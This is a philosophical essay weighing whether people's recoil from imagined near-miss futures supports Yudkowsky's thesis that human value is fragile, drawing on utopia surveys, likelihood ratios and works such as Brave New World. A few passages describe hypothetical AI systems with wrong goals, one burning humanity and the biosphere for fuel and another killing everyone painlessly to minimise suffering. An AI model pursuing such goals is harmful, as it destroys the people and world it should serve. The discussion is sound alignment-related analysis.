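# Intuitions about imagined futures as evidence that human value is fragile

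## The claim that value is fragile and the imagined futures used to support it

The fragility of value is the thesis that getting one part of human values wrong can destroy nearly all the value of a future shaped by them. It grew out of discussions of artificial intelligence. The thesis implies that if people built a machine powerful enough to arrange the whole future, and gave it goals that almost matched their own, the remaining mismatch could make that future nearly worthless. The same problem would arise with a government or distant descendants who had the same power and the same small error in their values.

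Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, put the thesis forward in a blog essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009). He supports it partly with imagined futures, in which he describes a universe that went wrong in one respect and readers dislike what they picture. Philosophers call this reaction an intuition, meaning an immediate judgement about a described case, not derived from a stated argument. Ethicists have long used intuitions about invented cases as evidence. These intuitions, however, are about minds that fill all the space they can reach and last until the end of time, and nobody, philosophers included, has ever seen anything like that.

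### What the thesis claims

In its broadest form, the thesis is Yudkowsky's claim that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is steered by a goal system that has inherited human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals are the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals, so the thesis leaves room for present opinions to change. Yudkowsky says that if things go right, the future will look like a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he cannot empathise with and whose life stories he could never understand, and he would be happy with that. If things go wrong, he expects a universe tiled with paperclips, his stock example of something a powerful agent might want and no person would.

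Paperclips are a long way from human values, but the essay also makes a sharper claim about small errors. Yudkowsky claims that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would leave the future "null", though he does not say this of every dimension. A near-miss future is one shaped by values that match human values except in one or a few respects. The sharper claim is that some near-miss futures are worthless, meaning worth about as much as extinction on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

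People often confuse fragility with complexity of value, a separate thesis that human values have many parts and no short description. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry from the online forum that hosted much of this debate, defines both. It uses complexity to mean Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Fragility means that losing even a small part of the rules that make up human values could lead to results most people would now find unacceptable. The entry compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend.

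Yudkowsky's longer 2016 article, also titled *Complexity of value*, breaks the subject into smaller propositions. One is that value consists of a large number of independent facts. Another is that no simple principle, such as "maximise pleasure", reproduces those facts. Fragility is a further proposition, which he illustrates with an imaginary 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. A machine that has only 950 of the bytes may create 0% of the value, rather than the 95% one might have expected, because the missing 50 bytes could be the ones requiring that a conscious observer experience the good life.

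Human values could be complex without being fragile, or fragile without being complex. A shopping list of a thousand unrelated items has no short description, but a shopper who loses fifty of the items still has 95% of them, whereas a phone number is short and one wrong digit makes it useless. So evidence that human values have many parts does not by itself show that they are fragile. Yudkowsky's article quotes the philosopher William Frankena's inventory of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, adventure and good reputation. The inventory is decent evidence of complexity, but it leaves open whether a world without adventure would be slightly worse or worthless.

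In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest thinking of the value of the future as the product of many factors. With ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future with nine perfect scores and one zero would be worth 0.9 if value were the average of the scores, but 0 if it were their product. Under the product, even a future that scores 0.9 on every factor would be worth only about 0.35. Fragility is the claim that human value behaves like the product, at least for some factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a milder view, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value of the best one, and they grant that even this is not intuitively obvious.

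One way to find out which factors multiply is to set a single factor to zero, leave the others high, and ask what the resulting world is worth. Yudkowsky tries to do this with his imagined futures.

### The imagined futures

In one of them, boredom is missing, by which he means the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. He asks the reader to imagine a mind that contains almost the whole specification of human value, including nearly all the morals and metamorals, except this desire. The mind spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimised experience throughout all the space it can ever affect.

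Another mind contains almost the whole specification of which feelings humans most enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings are supposed to be about something outside themselves. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, a reference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives a person any experiences they want while cutting them off from reality. If the mind had pursued both the feelings and the things they are about, the future would have been good. Instead, he finds it boring and repetitive, because the mind's sense of incredible novelty is false.

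Yudkowsky then reverses the case and imagines an agent with every aspect of human value except that it places no value on subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody savours them, because the agent is not conscious and nobody else is there. He is not quite sure that such an agent is possible, and he admits that consciousness still confuses him. But he has no doubt that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

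These futures differ in how close they are to human values. The mind without boredom is the clearest case of a single missing value, since Yudkowsky stipulates that it has nearly everything else. The mind that chases feelings starts with only a specification of enjoyable feelings. He never says that it also cares about justice or freedom, so it may be missing much more than one value. The unconscious discoverer lacks consciousness, on which many other goods plausibly depend. Most people would say that love and beauty are good partly because someone experiences them. The unconscious discoverer is therefore the most convincing example of a single omission that ruins everything, but also a poor guide to the effect of omitting something more ordinary.

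Yudkowsky thinks only a few values are critical in this way. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list of things whose individual loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these few things. Such a species would lack most of Frankena's inventory, so Yudkowsky's version of the fragility thesis is compatible with losing many values, provided the critical ones survive.

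Yudkowsky has continued to use imagined futures, including in the online material he and Nate Soares published to accompany their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In one piece, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable about engineers who take comfort in the thought that their AI will at least have complicated values. The AI burns humanity and the biosphere for fuel, does the same to young alien civilisations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human-shaped figures dance. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but they have no audience and the AI feels nothing. The scene has variety without consciousness, so it resembles the case of the unconscious discoverer, except that nothing is discovered. But because the parable describes a massacre before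 it describes the shows, a reader who recoils may be recoiling from the killing rather than from the shows, and the parable gives no way to separate the two reactions.

In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky never explains how a reader's dislike of an imagined future is supposed to support the thesis. Muehlhauser and Helm, two colleagues at the institute he co-founded, were more explicit in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe, exactly as stated and for ever. Given the principle that only pleasure counts, it fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. They also imagine a similarly powerful machine that aims to minimise human suffering, which would find a way to kill everyone painlessly.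 They infer from "our intuitive negative reaction to hypothetical worlds" of maximised pleasure that pleasure is not the only thing people value.

That inference is fairly modest, and it supports only the conclusion that human value is complex. If people recoil even mildly from a world full of pleasure, something other than pleasure probably matters to them. Showing that the pleasure in such a world counts for nothing would take a good deal more. Muehlhauser and Helm do not rely on reactions alone even for the modest conclusion, and they also survey research on human motivation and moral psychology. Inferring fragility from the same recoil is a larger step, and so far it has less support.

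### What Yudkowsky argues without the pictures

A large part of his case needs no imagined future. He acknowledges that the essay mostly states its conclusion, and that the full defence is spread across about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. But the essay does sketch two arguments that would stand even if every reader were indifferent to the imagined futures.

The first is that human values do not arise in all minds. Yudkowsky's example is boredom. He distinguishes wanting something as a means from wanting it for its own sake, in reply to an optimist who might say that boredom evolved because it was useful, so any mind that thrives will have it. Any agent that learns has to divide its effort between trying new options and using the best one found so far, which computer scientists call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent that explores purely as a means will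 stop when further search is no longer worthwhile, and from then on it will repeat its best option. Humans keep wanting some novelty even then. Natural selection produced separate desires that happened to serve reproduction, rather than a single goal of reproducing from which humans work out what else to want. These desires persist even when they no longer serve that purpose. Human boredom is therefore an accident of one species' history, and most possible minds would lack it.

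His other argument is that nothing else in the universe steers towards what humans value. Valuable things appear because some agent that values them acts to make them. A paperclip maximiser chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and it has no further standard by which to judge that goal a mistake. If the brains or machines that hold human values disappear, or if someone alters those values in the wrong dimension, the values will not return, because "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". Yudkowsky and Soares add that most possible minds do not want a varied universe with room for other kinds of mind, so a powerful one is likely to use up the resources that any other civilisation in its region would need.

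In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this style of argument would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, and minds that embody value are rare, then our distant descendants are as unlikely to embody value as the machines are. Hanson doubts both premises. Joy and happiness seem to him likely to be common, and he thinks past training predicts something about later wants. A commenter on the review compares value to an engine. Most ways of putting iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to the blueprint will break one, but a competent engineer can alter the design and keep it running. On this view the argument doesn't condemn all change, but it still condemns change that nobody guides, and a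 fair amount of cultural change in human history looks unguided.

An engine still runs after it is repainted but not after its spark plugs are removed, and a mechanic who is unsure which kind of part is in question can turn the key to find out. We cannot test imagined futures this way. The arguments about minds and steering make it believable that a mind without boredom would settle on one experience and repeat it, though one might doubt even this of a mind that still cared about friendship and knowledge. But the arguments do not establish what the endless repetition is worth. The warning that nothing would be left to want the lost value also does not apply to the rest of human value, since by stipulation the mind still has all the rest and acts on it.

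For futures very far from human values, such as the paperclip universe, Yudkowsky's general arguments provide most of the support, and few people need to imagine the scene to agree that paperclips are no substitute for a civilisation. For near misses, those arguments establish at most what the future would be like, for example that it would replay one experience for ever. The conclusion that such a future would be worth nothing rests on how the description strikes people.

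### From a description to a general claim

Laid out in order, the reasoning from an imagined future to the fragility thesis goes like this:

1. An author writes a description of a near-miss future, usually a sentence or a paragraph long.
2. A reader forms a mental picture of it, and fills in whatever the description leaves out.
3. The reader compares the picture with the present, often with their own life.
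4. The reader recoils.
5. The reader concludes that the future is worthless.
6. The reader generalises: other futures that miss human values by a little must be worthless too.

Yudkowsky describes the mind without boredom in about sixty words. He says that its experience is highly optimised but not what the experience is, so each reader has to supply one. A reader who imagines a tune stuck on repeat has pictured something quite unlike a reader who imagines the best hour of a happy marriage. Readers then compare this picture with a life full of varied plans and people. Their recoil may well include some boredom of their own, although the imagined mind is never bored. Going from "dull" to "worth no more than extinction" is a further, large step. The argument then generalises from boredom to values that nobody has mentioned, and the researcher Katja Grace has objected to this step because the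 chosen cases may be unrepresentative.

An early mistake carries over into the later steps. If someone pictures a prisoner quietly going mad, their comparison may be honest and their recoil sincere, but they will be responding to the wrong future.

Yudkowsky, on the other hand, thinks people imagine strange futures too favourably. Those who want to be open-minded about alien values picture exotic civilisations they could learn to admire, and never think of an alternative awful enough to shock them. On this view, the short, bleak descriptions correct a mistake readers were already making. That may be right. People asked in the abstract about "a future with very different values" probably do fail to rule out some dreadful possibilities. But a description vivid enough to shock a reader out of complacency about a worthless future might shock the same reader just as much when the future is a good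 one.

### When a recoil is evidence

This last worry has a precise form. A reaction is evidence that a future is worthless only if the reaction is likelier when the future is worthless than when it is not. How often people recoil from worthless futures is one number. How often they recoil from described futures that would in fact be good is a separate number, the false alarm rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and the ratio says how far a recoil should move anyone's opinion:

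*odds that the future is worthless, after the recoil = odds before the recoil × likelihood ratio*

This example uses invented figures and assumes, for simplicity, that a future is either worthless or good but strange, with even odds of each. If judges recoil from 90% of worthless futures and 60% of good but strange ones, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, and a recoil raises the probability that the future is worthless from 50% to 60%. Out of 100 futures of each kind, judges would recoil from 90 worthless ones and 60 good ones, so 90 of the 150 recoils would be from worthless futures. If the false alarm rate, meaning the share of good but strange futures that judges recoil from, were 10% instead of 60%, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%.

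| False alarm rate (invented) | Likelihood ratio of a recoil | Probability of worthlessness after a recoil | Probability after no recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |

The judges in every row are equally confident and equally good at spotting worthless futures, which they reject 90% of the time. They differ only in how often they wrongly reject good futures, which is their false alarm rate. So someone who sees how strongly and reliably people reject the mind without boredom learns about the 90% rate but not about the false alarm rate.

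In the last column, where the false alarm rate is 60%, a recoil raises even odds that a future is worthless only to 60%, while the absence of a recoil lowers them to 20%. Judges who recoil easily are therefore more informative when they don't recoil. This holds only if they recoil from most worthless futures, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people living on or around a restored Earth. Hardly anyone would recoil from it, but they argue that it could still lose most of the value the future might have had. A future that lost most of that value would not necessarily be worthless, but the example suggests that a future can sound delightful despite a serious flaw. If judges recoiled from only 70% of worthless futures and from 60% of good ones, a recoil would raise even odds to 54% and its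 absence would lower them to 43%, so their reactions would be weak evidence either way.

How confident someone ends up also depends on their starting odds. Suppose Yudkowsky's general arguments have already persuaded someone that a certain near-miss future is 80% likely to be worthless. If they recoil when they picture it, and that recoil has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to about 86%. They will feel very confident while picturing that future, but nearly all of their confidence will have come from the arguments, so it would be a mistake to count the picture as a second, independent proof.

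Many weak reactions can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten judges whose independent reactions each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would give a combined ratio of about 58, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 98%. But ten people who read the same sixty words and share the human dislike of monotony will tend to make the same mistakes, so their combined reactions are little better evidence than one person's.

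All of this assumes that a future can be good even if people recoil from it. Some readers will doubt this, especially if they agree with Yudkowsky that only human brains contain the standard of value, because it may then seem that humans can't be wrong about what is good. But on his account the standard includes metamorals, the means by which people revise their first responses, and he expects a good future to be full of things he could not understand. People's first reaction to a paragraph about a future can therefore differ from what they would conclude after understanding that future properly, even though both are products of human values. A false alarm is a case where people recoil from the description but would judge the future good if they understood it.

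Nobody can measure the false alarm rate directly, because there are no futures of known worth on which to test people's judgments. One can instead look for causes that would make a person recoil from a good future as readily as from a worthless one, such as a slanted description, a failure to imagine what life there would be like, or attachment to the way things are now. The more of a recoil these causes explain, the closer the recoil's likelihood ratio is to 1.

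## How the description of a future shapes the reaction to it

If good futures also sound bad when described, people will recoil from them as well as from worthless ones, and the false alarm rate will be high. Writers since Plato have described societies they thought ideal, which provides plenty of material for checking this. Nobody knows whether these utopias would be good, but they show how readers respond when an author tries hard to make a world sound attractive.

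### Karnofsky's survey of utopias

Around 2017 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked several hundred people on an online survey platform to rate how good different descriptions of utopia sounded. He used the most appealing ones he could find in the literature and several he wrote himself. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

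Another part of the survey asked about single properties of an ideal world, and people largely agreed on these. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all averaged 4.5 or more, according to his follow-up essay, *Visualizing Utopia*. In a 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he added that most people also approved of everyone living healthily to 100, or even to 1,000.

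The highest-scoring description was about freedom. People in it can do whatever they like so long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy or sell anything and choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Karnofsky had written it to appeal to libertarians, alongside a utopia with a wise and just government and others meant for conservatives. His respondents leaned so far left that he thought Hillary Clinton would have won an election among them by 50 or 60 points, yet they ranked freedom first and the wise government last. People he met at an academic conference on utopias told him that any world an author describes too specifically feels totalitarian, which may explain the result.

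Taken literally, the winning description is of a world where everyone is happy, wealthy and fulfilled, and has plenty of friends. Few theories of what makes a life go well imply that such a world would be bad, but the description still averaged less than 4.

The survey makes it plausible that a description of a whole world, written to please, will usually fall well short of pleasing everyone, but it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. An average a little under 4 could come from mild approval, and people can rate a world low without thinking it worthless. The averages also don't show whether most people were lukewarm or whether high and low ratings cancelled out. The sample was politically lopsided, and the government description may have lost to the freedom one because of how Karnofsky wrote them, though he doubts this.

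People may like the parts so much more than the wholes partly because each added detail gives more readers something to dislike. If a description contains six details, and each independently puts off 10% of readers, about 47% of readers will dislike at least one. Karnofsky tested one such detail by showing each respondent one of three worlds at random: one where people have many lovers, one where they are faithful to a single partner, and one where they choose. None of the three scored well. He takes this as a sign that consensus is impossible, since some people liked one arrangement and some the other. That doesn't explain why the version with a choice also did badly, since it offered both groups what they wanted. Perhaps respondents minded what other people would choose.

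The two halves of the survey also differ in how much of life they would change. The properties that scored 4.5 or more each remove an evil and leave the rest of life unchanged, whereas a utopia replaces nearly everything. So the gap may depend less on the number of details than on how much of the present a reader would have to give up. Yudkowsky's imagined futures also replace everything, and he did not try to make them sound appealing.

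### Why detailed utopias sound bad

Karnofsky argues that detailed utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction from struggle. Friends bond over shared trouble, and much humour is at somebody's expense, so a world without conflict seems to have no room for the friendships people have now.

Imagined futures sound homogeneous because an author with a few pages can describe only a few ways of living, and readers take these to be the only ones available. Any one way of life suits only a minority. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) found that most people sampled in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured one of four utopias, called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. Four is a small number for such different countries, but someone who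 longs for a simpler life close to nature will probably not enjoy a page about a Futurist world in which everybody lives the same way.

Imagined futures sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they cannot easily name, and a description of a future leaves those things out. This reaction overlaps with status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one, but a reader who senses that something is missing from a short description is right.

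Karnofsky illustrates this with *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, choose a new place to work each morning, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence of an encyclopaedia's summary sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but he pictures fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. The summary later mentions a code of conduct and counsellors who supervise behaviour, which partly supports his suspicion, but he had formed it before reading that part.

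An author can avoid some of this by giving less detail. The freedom description in Karnofsky's survey resembles Nozick's proposed utopia of many voluntary communities, which people can leave if they are unhappy. Readers of such a description can assume that whatever they like about their own life will survive. But Karnofsky thinks nobody finds the place very compelling, because nobody can picture it. If the author adds daily routines, readers can picture it but begin to dislike it.

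This trade-off especially hurts Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, because he describes the repetition specifically but is vague about the repeated experience, which might be wonderful. He could correctly reply that the repetition is the premise of the case, not an effect of his style. A universe that replays one experience really is uniform, whereas *Walden Two* may only sound uniform because a summary is short. But readers dislike uniformity in both cases, and someone who recoils whenever a world sounds uniform will recoil from some good worlds that are merely hard to describe.

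In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky arranges possible utopias on a scale. At the conservative end is the present world without cancer, which is hard to object to but not very exciting. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. He says one version of this would be a particular nice moment repeated forever, with no memory of the past to make it boring. This is very nearly the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky describes. Karnofsky calls the radical end "off-the-charts dull, homogeneous, and alien" and includes it only to complete the scale. So a future can differ from human values in only one respect and still look as different from present life as any future could. If Karnofsky's diagnosis is right, readers will recoil from such a future whether or not it is worthless.

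He also imagines a waiting room with four doors. One leads to the present world without its clearest evils, another to the world of constant pleasure, and the other two to worlds in between. People pick a door and can arrange to come back later and pick again. Karnofsky finds this arrangement somewhat satisfying, although he wouldn't say so of any of the four worlds alone. The pleasure is the same as in the original description, but now people have chosen it and can leave. Part of the aversion to endless bliss may therefore be a reaction to its being compulsory. Yudkowsky's case differs in that people can't leave and nobody there would want to.

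### *Brave New World*

The characters in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) have peace, wealth and advanced technology, but hardly any reader wants to join them. The book is famous for turning a utopia into a dystopia, which Karnofsky suspects is easier than it looks. Readers worry about dullness, sameness and strangeness as soon as a future becomes detailed, and Huxley encourages each of these worries. The state engineers and raises all the children. A boy recalls with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. Later a character called the Savage demands the right to be unhappy, and he still claims it after Mustapha Mond, one of the world's rulers, tells him that it includes old age, syphilis, hunger, typhoid and torture.

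Abolishing hunger and disease sounds like progress when each change is listed as a separate property of a future world, but sinister when Mond boasts of it in Brave New World. Karnofsky's respondents gave a world without hunger nearly the highest possible rating, and people don't want typhoid to return, yet readers of the novel easily side with the Savage.

Karnofsky observes that many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters in Huxley's novel do. He thinks the changes in sexual norms are more good than bad, because people who prefer monogamy can generally still have it without pressure. The real change was gradual and involved only some people, whereas everyone in the novel has changed and has no choice about it. Karnofsky thinks someone who lived through the last 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about changes that would horrify a person who met them all at once.

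*Brave New World* is a poor example of a good future that merely sounds bad. Its rulers stunt embryos to produce a caste of labourers and use electric shocks to teach infants to fear books, so a reader who recoils is responding to real harms. Huxley also describes this world in a sinister tone, and readers' reactions to the book don't show how much the harms and the tone each contributed. Finding out would require describing the same world in different ways and comparing the reactions.

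### Benjamin Franklin in the twenty-first century

Yudkowsky tried something similar in *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay he wrote in January 2009, the same month as *Value is Fragile*. A eutopia is a future that is very good, whether or not it sounds good when described. Yudkowsky keeps the world fixed and changes the judge, imagining Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". A good future, he argues, should have the same effect on people today, and it would disturb us because it was better, not because it had a hidden flaw.

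Benjamin Franklin, if brought to the present, could look around for himself, but the reader of an imagined future has only a short description, and the reaction depends heavily on what it includes. An honest informant could tell Franklin that people now spend much of the day staring at lit glass, that they raise billions of animals in sheds, and that a few governments could burn the world's largest cities within hours. An equally honest informant could tell him that most adults can read, that few parents lose a child, and that smallpox, which killed his four-year-old son, no longer exists. Both would be describing the same world, but probably only the first description would make Franklin recoil.

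The Franklin case itself rests on intuition. Nobody can ask Franklin how he would react, and everyone who is confident that the present is better than the eighteenth century grew up in it. But if Yudkowsky is right about him, Franklin's disgust would be a false alarm. The case makes such false alarms plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

People also make the opposite mistake of admiring an imagined future they should reject. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay on planning for the world after superhuman AI, points out that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian, and predicts that any utopia we design today will look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants. Perhaps Plato and later utopian writers should have recoiled from the societies they described, but they didn't. If Franklin would shudder at a good world and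 Plato could admire a bad one, people's reactions may depend more on the tastes of their own time than on how good the imagined world is.

Yudkowsky also experimented on himself, as *Eutopia is Scary* describes. He set out to write fiction about a better world in which he would feel out of place, and he included every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. In this world there are no textbooks, and people consider it rude to discuss science in public for the same reason that it is rude to give away the ending of a film. To his surprise, the result attracted him more than any of his serious proposals, and he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. His aversion had faded as he became familiar with the world. But he also distrusts the attraction, and suspects that people are better off not picturing their ideal future in too much detail.

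He dismisses people's discomfort with a good future, yet in the same month he uses their dislike of the mind without boredom as an argument, which seems inconsistent. His brief reply is that most possible changes make the world worse and "only a very few discomforts stem from things getting better". He says that arguing an idea must be right because it shocks people is one of the most annoying non sequiturs.

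That makes the two essays consistent, but it also means that recoiling from a change is no evidence that the change is bad. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to the world, only 10 of them improvements, and people recoil from 90% of the good changes and 90% of the bad ones. They recoil from 9 good changes and 891 bad ones, so 99% of the changes they recoil from are bad. But 99% of all the changes were bad to start with, so the recoil adds no information. It is also doubtful that near misses are like changes picked at random, since they come from an agent with nearly all human values. How often such an agent produces something good is the question the fragility thesis is supposed to answer.

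Yudkowsky has a better defence that he doesn't spell out. He writes that "Utopia is reassuring, unsurprising, and dull", whereas eutopia is scary. The futures in *Value is Fragile* are monotonous or empty, not scary in that way. So perhaps we can learn a lot about whether a future is bad from finding it tedious, but little from finding it frightening. This defence would work if good futures seldom sounded dull.

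### Dull worlds and dull pages

Readers have long found utopias boring. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the magazine *Tribune* in December 1943, called Charles Dickens "almost unique" among modern writers in being able to give a convincing picture of happiness. The Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, have no human failings. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes from the same essay, Orwell calls them "remarkably dreary creatures" who avoid quarrels, disorder and physical love and seem rather glad to die. Dickens had an easier task because the happy family in *A Christmas Carol* is poor and its happiness lasts for a day, which gives readers something to compare it with.

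The Houyhnhnms' lives are dull, and a human reader who finds them boring has probably judged correctly, but other worlds are dull only to read about. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, remarked that a book about a world where everyone is rich and happy and there is no conflict would be incredibly boring. A novel about most happy marriages would be boring too, but that doesn't mean the marriages are failures. The utopias that Karnofsky thinks most successful today, *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, get most of their action from dealings with hostile civilisations outside the utopia.

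Some audiences have liked utopias without conflict. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a visitor to the future walks around while people explain how wonderful everything is, and there is no dark secret. It sounds rather boring to Karnofsky, but he notes that it was very successful in its day and that people started societies based on its ideals. Some of the present distaste for utopias may therefore arise because readers have grown up on dystopias and expect a catch.

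Authors can satisfy such readers by leaving in some of the flaws. *My favorite depiction of utopia* praises the epilogue of a web novel, *Worth the Candle*, because its utopia is imperfect despite the unlimited power behind it, and some characters prefer the world they had before. Readers still disagree about which worlds are desirable. Karnofsky, in *Utopia links*, recommends a short story with the warning that some readers will find it utopian and others dystopian, and some of Yudkowsky's readers defended a world he wrote as a failed utopia.

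Tedium is therefore also an unreliable sign, at least when it comes from reading a description. In Yudkowsky's main example, it can't even show that the inhabitants would be bored.

### What people ask for in a perfect world

Psychologists have also asked people to set the terms of an ideal life themselves, so that their answers don't depend on an author's description. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 5,650 people in 27, what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health or self-esteem they would choose on a scale from 0 to 100. On average people wanted about 70 to 80. In the first study more than a third asked for perfect health, but fewer than one in ten asked for complete happiness. When people set the levels of morality, friendliness, safety from crime and six other goods in their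 own nation, the averages were between about 67 and 78.

When people were asked how long they would like to live if they aged normally, their median answer was 90 years. With a magic pill for eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and 29% wanted to live forever.

On this evidence, a future that pushes any one good thing to its limit will sound wrong to most people, even without any mention of galaxies or alien minds. It is harder to say whether they are right. In a short article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hornsey suggests that his participants may have accurate intuitions about how to live a fulfilling life. If so, a lack of enthusiasm for a world of pure pleasure is sound judgement, but wanting 75% of the possible happiness does not mean thinking that 100% would be worthless.

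Other features of the answers look more like attachment to the familiar, or like noise. A median of 120 is only about 40 years above present life expectancy, and a healthy 119-year-old might not be content with it. Karnofsky's respondents, who only had to approve of a world rather than choose a lifespan for themselves, were fairly happy with 1,000 years. Between Hornsey and colleagues' two studies, the answers about a normal lifespan hardly changed, but the median answer about eternal youth rose from 150 years to 500 in Peru and fell from about 200 to 120 in China. The studies sampled different people, a few hundred at most in each sample, and medians are unstable when answers range from 80 years to forever. Still, people seem to have fairly settled views about lives like their own and much less settled views about lives they have never seen.

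The wording of the scales may have affected the answers. The top of the happiness scale read "only happiness, no sadness ever", and the top of the morality scale was absolute morality in all things, which can sound oppressive. Some people who chose 80 may have been put off by the label at the top. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lifespan question had no such label and most people still named a modest figure.

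*What could be?* (Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) analysed studies in which participants both described a future and rated it. The researchers asked 509 North Americans to spend a few minutes writing about an ideal future in which a problem they cared about, such as economic inequality or climate change, no longer existed. The participants then rated what they had imagined. About 72% belonged to a group that found their own future desirable, 22% were neutral about it, and 6% had imagined a future they did not want.

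More than a quarter of these people set out to describe an ideal future and ended up with one they didn't clearly like, even though they had written it themselves. Some were probably careless, since they were doing paid online tasks. The 6%, about 30 people, used more hopeless language than those who liked their futures, so they may have been expressing despair about the problem. The other 72% liked what they described. When a future is the present with one problem solved, most people can picture it and like what they see, but Yudkowsky's readers have to picture a universe in which almost nothing of the present remains.

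## What people get wrong when they imagine living in another world

Even a fair description of another world leaves readers to work out what life there is like, and they usually do this by imagining themselves in it. This works well enough for choosing a holiday, but badly when the inhabitants differ from the reader in the respect that the example is about.

### Repetition without boredom

Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom that replays one experience over and over. Many readers who recoil from it are probably imagining how bored they would be by the thousandth replay, although the mind enjoys that replay as much as the first. Researchers who study the experience machine use the term "imaginative resistance" for this sort of failure to accept what a thought experiment stipulates.

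Other readers may accept that the mind never tires of its experience and still find the repetition pointless, because the millionth replay adds nothing to the first. Both groups would say that the future sounds awful, so we can't tell from their reactions alone whether they object to boredom or to pointless repetition.

Changing the case would help separate these two reactions. Suppose a trillion different minds each live through the experience once, without knowing about the others. Nobody experiences anything twice, so readers whose horror came from imagined boredom should feel much less of it, but those who think repetition itself has no worth should object as strongly as before.

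Everyday pleasures suggest that boredom accounts for much of the horror at endless replay. When people don't get bored with something, they seldom think that later instances are worth less. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, similarly suggests that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. But people drink water and tea between other activities, and a universe of nothing but tea-drinking would still strike most of them as a waste.

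### Yudkowsky's defence of boredom

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that only some kinds of repetition should bore people. They shouldn't get bored with breathing or obeying the laws of physics, because this low-level repetition supports everything else they do. They also shouldn't get bored with thinking, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence, because these activities leave room for endless variety. Novelty matters at the levels in between. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be bad, even with slightly different pixel colours each time, because the player would learn nothing new.

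He grants that human boredom probably doesn't work like this. He is describing how boredom should work in the long run, and he expects the actual emotion to respond to cruder things, such as predictability and effort. So he is defending a value, a steady supply of things worth learning, and a judge could apply that value even to a mind that never feels bored. This strengthens his example, but it also means that a reader's shudder at the thousandth replay is at best a rough guide to that value, because the shudder comes from the cruder emotion.

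Whether something counts as repetition also depends on how closely one looks. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game different until it can watch its own code run. It then sees the same routines evaluating positions and sorting moves, and the games all seem alike, though they are as varied as before. He also imagines aliens, more easily bored than humans, who might look at one day in one human life and not bother with the rest of us. Hardly anyone would take their reaction as evidence that all the other human lives add nothing.

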